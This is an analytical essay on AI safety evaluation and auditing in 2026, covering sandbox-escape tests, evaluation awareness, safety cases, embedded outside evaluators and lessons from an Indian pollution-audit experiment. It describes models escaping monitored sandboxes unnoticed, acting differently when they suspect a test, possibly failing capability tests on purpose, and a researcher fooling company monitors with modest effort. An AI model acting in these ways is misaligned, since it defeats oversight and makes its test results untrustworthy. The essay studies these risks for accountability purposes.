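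A fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is large and would be hard to explain by chance in a test of any reasonable size, but 3.1 per cent is still about 1 scenario in 32. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, since most real work presumably offers less temptation than a sandbox with holes in it, but the test doesn't show by how much.

AISI researchers told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64 per cent of runs. When it tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45 per cent of the time. Earlier models had succeeded in fewer than 15 per cent of their attempts. If Mythos 5.2 refused at the same rate in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs there. The monitor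 caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

These results are consistent with Anthropic's. Mythos 5.2 seldom left the sandbox unless asked to, but when asked, it was much better than earlier models at leaving unnoticed. Because it is better at escaping, its safety depends more heavily on its tendencies, which are harder to test than its abilities.

AISI also found that the pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. Critics can reasonably point out that it may have behaved better as a result, though a model can consider that possibility without believing it or acting on it. It would also help to know how often Mythos 5.2 considers this during real work. If the rate there is also 96 per cent, considering it doesn't help the model tell tests from real work. If the rate is 5 per cent, the model can distinguish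 them very well, and its test results deserve much less trust.

Anthropic has a more direct measure of whether a model acts differently because it thinks it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36 per cent, Mythos 5.1 in 35 per cent and Opus 5 in 32 per cent.

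cheema's complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. In some of those transcripts, for instance, the model might have refused a harmful request that it would otherwise have carried out. In others it might have gone along with one because it thought nobody would get hurt. The 43 per cent figure covers both.

Defenders of the rating can argue that Mythos 5.2 behaves far better than Mythos 5 on the same test, and that Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would still apply if the model did misbehave. Mowshowitz (2026), a tough critic, tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk is low. He also describes such ratings as "a function of vibes", meaning that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but then makes a judgement that the data alone don't determine, although he thinks the judgement is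 usually good. Sceptics can reply that a well-behaved model and a model that is good at spotting tests could both score 3.1 per cent. Anthropic partly accepts this point and says, according to Help Net Security, that the model's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its real behaviour harder to predict.

Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 scored almost the same in the sandbox, although Opus 5.5 recognised tests less often in the audit. This is slight evidence against the sceptical reading, because if recognising tests were the main reason for good sandbox scores, Mythos 5.2 should have done noticeably better. But two models are too few to settle this, and the audit and the sandbox are different tests.

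A more direct experiment would be to find the internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppress it, and run the sandbox scenarios again. A result of 4 or 5 per cent would suggest that Mythos 5.2 is better behaved than Mythos 5. If the figure rose to 30 per cent, most of the improvement would probably be due to the model recognising the tests. The experimenters would need to check that they had suppressed the right activity and hadn't just confused the model.

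The evidence so far gives decent support to the claim that Mythos 5.2 is safer than Mythos 5 in this kind of situation. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the risk is "low", partly because Anthropic hasn't defined "low" with a number. One reader might take it to mean a 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe and another 1 in 100,000, and both could agree with the rating.

### Safety cases and how they fail

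A safety case is supposed to turn such a judgement into something that other people can check. It starts with a claim, gives an argument for why the claim follows from certain facts, and supplies evidence for those facts. Buhl, Korbak and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out one of the simpler kinds, an inability argument. Applied to cyberattacks, it might run like this:

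- **Claim:** releasing the model will not unacceptably increase the risk of serious cyberattacks.
- **Argument:** a serious attack requires certain skills, and the model lacks them even with good tools and plenty of time.
- **Evidence:** the model failed tasks that required those skills, and the testers did everything they reasonably could to help it succeed.

A critic of an inability argument can object that the list of skills may be incomplete, that the tests may have been too hard in some irrelevant way, or that the model may have failed on purpose. Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. In August, OpenAI could no longer make this argument with confidence for Astra. A safety case for a model like that therefore has to rely on the model's good behaviour or on safeguards around it, and both are harder to prove.

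Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the reasoning for the "low" rating in eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it has not noticed is "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The report lists limitations, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may have caught errors but can hardly count as independent.

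This is much better than a bare assurance because a reader can see which claims the conclusion depends on. But readers can still get very different answers from the same words. If "very unlikely" means 2 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 40 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is 0.8 per cent, or 1 in 125. If they mean 5 per cent and 50 per cent, it is 2.5 per cent, about three times as high. These numbers are not Anthropic's, and most people would not consider either result low for a catastrophe.

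Anthropic supports its claim that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. It says each line alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is legitimate if they are independent. If each reduced the odds to a third, all four together would reduce them to 1/81 of their original value. But if the earlier models also recognised the tests Anthropic used to judge them, its experience with those models shares a weakness with the new tests, and the combined reduction is smaller.

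On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines that call for companies to produce a safety case, a structured set of safety documents, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Most testing happens later than this. According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the safety case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Among other things, developers should look for flawed training environments that reward cheating, track whether a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, and keep tamper-proof records of what every agent did. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

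OpenAI recommends that someone other than a case's author look for flaws in the argument and write a "dissent report" with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. Auditors should have enough access to check the case. The company should also have a plan to pause every run that relied on the case if someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security hole. OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice when it published them.

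The dissent report helps because people who have spent months building a model are badly placed to notice its flaws, and a colleague whose job is to disagree may see more. The individual vetoes also help, because one worried leader doesn't have to persuade the others. However, all of these people work for the company and read much the same evidence.

A safety case can also fail because it describes the wrong system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. They then define its conditions of use and the harms to prevent. OpenAI's July test shows how the first step can go wrong. A case that drew the boundary around each agent's sandbox might have looked sound, but the agents communicated through a shared internal service. Long, who studies safety assurance at the University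 of York, argues that methods that work for ordinary machines run into unsolved scientific questions when applied to advanced AI. For example, it is difficult to define the operating conditions of an agent that can choose where to go on the internet.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) objects to plans that would let companies continue until outside auditors find a safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. He expects the result to be "safetywashing", in which companies carry on as dangerously as before with a stamp of approval. He also compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the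 edge, when the brakes may work less well than the driver expected.

If Westover is right that nobody can make a compelling safety case for a dangerous model, honest auditors would reject every such case, and the plan would amount to a halt. His argument therefore depends on auditors giving in to pressure. They plausibly would, but that is a reason to protect them from pressure as well as a reason to doubt safety cases. A written case is also useful after a bad decision, because investigators can find out which claim was false, which they can't do if the decision was based on "vibes".

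### What the two sides should expect to see

Many results from 2026 fit both positions. A low rate of misbehaviour in tests could come from a well-aligned model or from one that recognises when it is being tested, so more such results will not change either side's view much. The observations below would be more useful because the two sides should expect different results. The first two are probably the most informative, since they directly measure the gap between tests and real use. A developer could start on both with models it already has.

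| Observation | If training and safeguards are working | If tests make models look safer than they are | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's rate of misbehaviour on similar tasks in tests and in real work | About the same | Clearly higher in real work | Little public evidence |
| Behaviour when researchers suppress a model's internal signs of recognising a test | Little change | Much worse | cheema found little or no estimate of the effect for Mythos 5.2 |
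| Share of escape attempts that go unnoticed as models improve | Steady or falling, because monitors improve too | Rising | Higher for Mythos 5.2 than for earlier models in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox |
| New searches of old records with better tools | Few serious cases that earlier searches missed | Repeated discoveries of serious cases | A fourth Anthropic break-in, then no others as serious in about 481 million transcripts |
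| Failures in successive models | Rarer per task, and mostly caught early | Rare in tests, but increasingly skilful and late to be found in real work | Mostly clumsy, though companies found several only after months |
| Decisions on safety cases | Reviewers stop some runs, and later evidence supports them | Reviewers approve almost everything, including runs that later go wrong | OpenAI's guidelines are too new to judge |

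## What outside evaluators can see and what they have found

Most of the evidence that would fill in that table is on the developers' computers, so what outsiders can settle depends on how much a company lets them see. It also depends on whether they set out to evaluate a model or to audit the company that built it. Testing whether a model can break into a simulated bank is evaluation. An audit would also check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, whether it ran them on the model its staff use, and what it did with the results. Nearly all outside work on frontier models has been evaluation, and METR, the best-known outside evaluator, once had to explain that it did not claim to audit anyone.

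### What each kind of access lets an outsider conclude

An outsider with only a customer's account can prove that a released model does something harmful, and can publish the result without anyone's permission. A refusal is much less informative, because a customer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability, was trained to refuse, or had its answer blocked by a separate filter.

Early access lets outsiders test a model while the company can still change its plans. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The testers measured, among other things, how well the model could work by itself on long tasks and how much it knew about virology. Such results apply to the copies tested, and a later copy may be more capable.

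Even testing a model before its release can be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for embedding evaluators in AI companies: some of the worst failures may happen while a company is using a model internally, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The Hugging Face attack illustrates the first reason, because it involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no test of a finished product could have caught it.

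A version without safeguards lets testers measure a model's abilities separately from its filters. Britain's AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 in July without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Such a test reveals little about the product customers use, so testers need the version with safeguards too. Testing without safeguards also shifts some of the risk to the tester. After Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise, AISI had to publish its own incident report on 4 August.

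Outsiders with access to a model's internal activity, raw reasoning and training records can look for the causes of its behaviour. They can check whether a training task rewarded cheating, or whether a model that scored well had recognised the test. Preparing material for outside review can also help developers find problems. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

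None of this shows whether a company follows its own rules. To audit that, an outsider needs internal documents and conversations with staff, who may know that someone switched off a monitor last month or that nobody answered a warning. Companies have set their most restrictive terms on this kind of access.

### The evaluators and their terms

METR is a nonprofit that separated from the Alignment Research Center at the end of 2023. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can afford to work without fees from the companies it studies. It still depends on those companies for use of their models, and says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens.

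Companies usually read an evaluator's report before publication and may ask for cuts. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that the public version of METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato added that the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that METR hadn't intended the report as a formal oversight document.

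Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. AISI and its American counterpart, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, are government bodies, so they can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private groups lack. But they have relied mainly on the companies' cooperation.

Companies have a fair reason to limit what outsiders see, because an evaluator that works with several rivals is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

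When a company lets outsiders in, they can find problems that its own staff missed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and, according to METR (2026), disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort.

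METR nevertheless thought that current models would find this very hard. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. That is reassuring only if a model has to write its plans down, and AISI has since found that models can do more and more without writing. In October METR and Redwood Research published a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also found new weaknesses. Both companies deserve credit for inviting these tests.

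### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has been checking some of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In the first, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge whether the hidden passages changed the argument.

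The next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed a version dated 11 February and then a revised version that Anthropic sent it on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the revised version. METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places.

METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed a different argument about the same model. Anthropic had claimed, partly on the basis of a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6, that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer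 as a "no", which can matter in a survey of 20 people, where each answer is 5 per cent of the total.

METR's more important criticism was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI that speeds up research without replacing the researchers could also be dangerous, because people would have less time to notice and fix problems in each new model.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. The tests are decent evidence, but the absence of reports is weaker, particularly for AI research, since a developer that had automated its own research might not announce it.

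METR's original review prompted Anthropic to plan corrections to the report, and METR wrote a second review that anticipated them. In this updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged the argument inadequate. METR also published its original review and told readers to prefer it, which let them see what Anthropic had submitted before the corrections.

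Anthropic's August 2026 report was the next to go to METR. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold Anthropic to its mission, could have requested an outside review of that report but had not. METR reviewed two parts of it anyway, on very different terms.

The review of the section on misalignment, published on 20 October, was fairly light. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers in this position can check whether an argument makes sense but have to take the underlying facts on trust. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The right to veto still matters, because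 readers can't know how many reviews went unpublished.

### A factor of two

METR examined the August report's section on automated research in much more depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had a team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

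METR examined how much faster Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speed-up was due to AI. Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" the earlier rate, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

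Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, so the figure may be lower for messier work.

The difference between a speedup slightly under two times and one slightly over it matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if the increase is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay development concern models that can produce roughly this speedup.

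Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR could tell that the public version sounded more certain only because it had access to the private one.

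In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the review, gave a personal opinion that the public findings show Anthropic had crossed it by November. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

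Part of this disagreement is about wording. If AI explains 80 per cent of a doubling, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times. In that case, Anthropic has crossed the threshold if it means that total progress has doubled mainly because of AI, but not if it means that AI by itself has doubled it. More data wouldn't settle which meaning is right, and the confidence interval is too wide to show whether the threshold has been crossed even under the first meaning. A company that ties a safeguard to a number should say in advance how it will measure the number and what it will do if the estimate's range includes the threshold.

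Readers outside Anthropic and METR can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is credible, since rivals would benefit from details of how a laboratory doubled its pace. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with no connection to METR could read the same unredacted evidence and say whether it agreed with METR's conclusions. That would give the public another interpretation while keeping the evidence confidential.

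### Assurance levels

A light review and a deep one may both end with the sentence "we agree that the risk is low", so readers need a way to tell them apart. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. It argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to information that companies don't publish. The paper has 47 co-authors and is the founding framework of AVERI, an auditing institute that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

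An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the company is, so a dangerous company could still receive a very thorough audit. Financial accountants similarly distinguish limited assurance, which involves fewer checks, from reasonable assurance, which a full audit provides.

The lowest of the four levels is an audit of particular systems over a fixed period. At higher levels, auditors get more access, look at the whole organisation and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, they check continuously, using methods that would work even if the company were trying to deceive them.

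Suppose a company claims it monitors every job its agents run. In a basic audit, the auditor might read the policy and inspect a sample of jobs the company chose. In a more demanding audit, the auditor would choose the sample and compare the full list of jobs with the list of jobs the monitors received. But if the company supplies both lists, it could leave the same jobs off each. To rule that out, the auditor would need a source the company doesn't control, such as usage records kept by the data centre's operator.

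METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic seem closest to the lowest level, because a small team examined one question for a fixed period using evidence that Anthropic provided. The review was still some of the deepest outside work anyone has published. No outside review of a frontier developer has come near the top level, so none could rule out deliberate deception.

The levels don't address Cotra's objection that companies rarely make claims clear enough to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) partly addresses it by proposing that each assessment be built around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or refute.

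### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

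Anthropic began giving such access on 15 October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would receive it and publish its risk assessments, and that SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture would also act as evaluators. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analyses. Anthropic can still require some sensitive findings to be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

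This is close to what Amodei promised. But it is too early to know how much the new access adds, because most of METR's eleven-week assessment took place before that access began, and METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models for the assessment.

OpenAI's version is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab's access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

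| Outside team | People and time | What they can see | Company's say over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October | Nearly what Anthropic's risk team can see | No veto over risk analyses, but some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
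| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, and safety-case documents | Can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its task as finding out whether models try to subvert people's control over them or their successors. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These are the kind of specific claims that Cotra found missing. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because if a model could plan subversion without leaving readable reasoning, a search of internal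 records might miss an attempt.

Apollo's terms also restrict what it can publish from conversations with employees. Either OpenAI must formally confirm the information or Apollo must establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a team ran agents for a week without monitoring. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and no log records it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and how that limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule keeps gossip and mistakes out of Apollo's reports, but it also keeps out accurate information that exists only in someone's memory.

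Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, so a worried employee might hesitate to approach them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

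The restriction on Transluce is also serious, because outsiders know least about internal use. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the public won't learn what it finds about that model. The full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, so the committee could act on a bad result. Transluce has also secured the right to publish which access it asked for and which requests OpenAI refused. That term is useful for any outside evaluator, because it lets readers see what access the company refused.

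Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and notes that nobody forced it on OpenAI, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. He is right on the published terms, but OpenAI calls this a first phase and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, so it is fairer to describe the pledge as not yet kept than as broken.

### Whether embedded evaluators can stay independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

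The evidence that evaluators are close to AI companies comes largely from METR itself. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the standards for accountants, METR might have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic altogether. An accountant would generally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone at the company under audit.

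METR's published work is some evidence of its independence. In May it called Anthropic's argument inadequate, and in November it challenged the wording of a claim about Anthropic's own threshold. But both times it accepted that the risk was low. This could be because the risk really was low, or because METR is willing to criticise Anthropic's reasoning but reluctant to reach a conclusion that would force the company to stop. The first case in which METR thinks the risk is too high will be a better test of its independence.

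The staffing problem is easier to measure. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is a little over half a year of one person's work. Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts in its search for break-ins, and one person spending a minute on each would need more than 75 working years. Outsiders therefore have to use AI to read the records, and METR used its free tokens from Anthropic mostly for data analysis. When evaluators use a company's own model to analyse evidence about that company, they should repeat part of the work with another developer's model, because the company's model may have the same faults it is checking for or may judge them too leniently.

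Gyges's third charge is the hardest to answer. A bank supervisor has legal powers and can return without the bank's invitation, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. An evaluator that wants to return has a reason to be tactful, even if it takes no money. In November, Amodei proposed that the law should require embedded evaluators. Such a law could remove much of this pressure if it also prevented companies from replacing evaluators they disliked.

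Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Its choice of Accenture is in tension with this principle, because the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell AI services to large businesses. At OpenAI, Goodfire's researchers will study the inside of models mainly to help OpenAI's staff improve them, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. That may make the models safer, but people who help build a safeguard are poorly placed to judge whether it works. OpenAI's rules for assessors address some of these conflicts through disclosure and cooling-off periods.

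Embedded evaluators can also be more independent in one respect, because broad access lets them come across evidence that nobody meant to show them. Even a reviewer with no social ties to the company sees only the evidence it selected if they read only the report it prepared. Rotating staff regularly and adding a second team without ties to the company would preserve some of that advantage while making it harder for evaluators to start thinking like colleagues.

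## Who chooses and pays the auditors, and what the law can compel

METR takes no money from Anthropic, but Anthropic chose METR and could choose someone else next year. The conflict is worse in most industries, because the company under audit both chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who writes a damaging report may lose the client, and other companies may hear about it and hire someone more lenient. This can distort the results even without bribery. If clients keep the auditors who please them and drop the others, lenient auditors will end up with most of the work, even if they sincerely believe their own reports.

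The damage this does is usually hard to measure because nobody knows what an honest audit would have found. Four economists measured it in India, where a second team could return to the same factories and retest the same pollution.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to send the state regulator an audit every year. Each factory hired its own auditor. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, they could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for false reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

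Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe what happened when they and the regulator changed the system for some factories. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They randomly chose about half for the new system, which ran for two years, and left the other half under the old one. The new system made four changes:

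- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

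The researchers also sent engineers to re-check plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust, and that 73 per cent were in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found 59 per cent over the limit and only 19 per cent in that band. Many auditors had apparently invented numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

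Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits. The new system cut that by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where they had been assigned and their work was re-checked. Better incentives therefore improved reporting even without better auditors. Some false reporting remained, and readings still bunched just below the soot limit more than they should have.

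In response, the plants cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties, which gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to respond to honest reports. Plants slightly over a limit seldom faced a closure warning or a power cut, but plants more than ten times over it faced one of these penalties over 70 per cent of the time.

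Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, though, which suggests that the bonus helped. They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. They followed the plants for only two years, and warn that the engineers doing the re-checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

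### How much carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues think the same conflict of interest exists in every third-party audit market, but caution that their results may not apply to other industries. AI differs from factory pollution in several relevant ways.

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A public body could charge every frontier developer a fee and pay the auditors from the pooled money. This would do little by itself if each developer still chose its own auditor. METR already works for Anthropic without pay, but Anthropic still chooses who audits it.

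Random assignment is harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and auditing one textile plant was much like auditing another. There are perhaps half a dozen leading AI developers and not many more groups able to audit them, and METR's team needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to examine one question. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time in industries where learning about a client takes a lot of effort. A public body could appoint an AI auditor for three years with no renewal, so that the auditor could not win the next contract by being lenient. The auditor's staff might still hope for jobs at the company, which would call for a separate rule.

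Re-checking works best when two honest people would get the same answer. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, and a second AI auditor could check whether monitors covered every job an agent ran or whether a company carried out the tests it promised. But experts with the same evidence may disagree about whether the risk of catastrophe is "low". If an auditor's pay depended on matching a second opinion on such a question, the auditor would have a reason to guess what the other expert would say. It would be better to reserve accuracy bonuses for facts that someone can re-measure, and to publish disagreements about the rest.

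The arithmetic of re-checking also works differently when there are few audits. Suppose an auditor gains *g* by writing a false report and loses *L* if someone exposes it. If a share *q* of reports gets a re-check, and a re-check exposes a false report with probability *d*, an auditor who cares only about money will be honest when

$$q \times d \times L > g$$

Suppose a lenient report is worth $5 million to an auditor in future work. If 20 per cent of reports are re-checked and every re-check is accurate, an auditor who is caught has to lose more than $25 million for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. If re-checks expose only half of the false reports they cover, the auditor has to lose more than $50 million. At the 20 per cent rate, a Gujarat auditor who submitted ten false readings had about an 89 per cent chance that engineers would re-check at least one, but an AI auditor who writes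 two false reports would have only a 36 per cent chance. Because there are so few frontier developers, re-checking every important audit, at least in part, makes more sense than copying Gujarat's rate.

Gujarat's regulator could also shut down a factory. Even perfectly honest AI auditors could change very little if nobody has to act on their findings.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control:

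1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensures that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and hears from both the internal team and the outside auditor.

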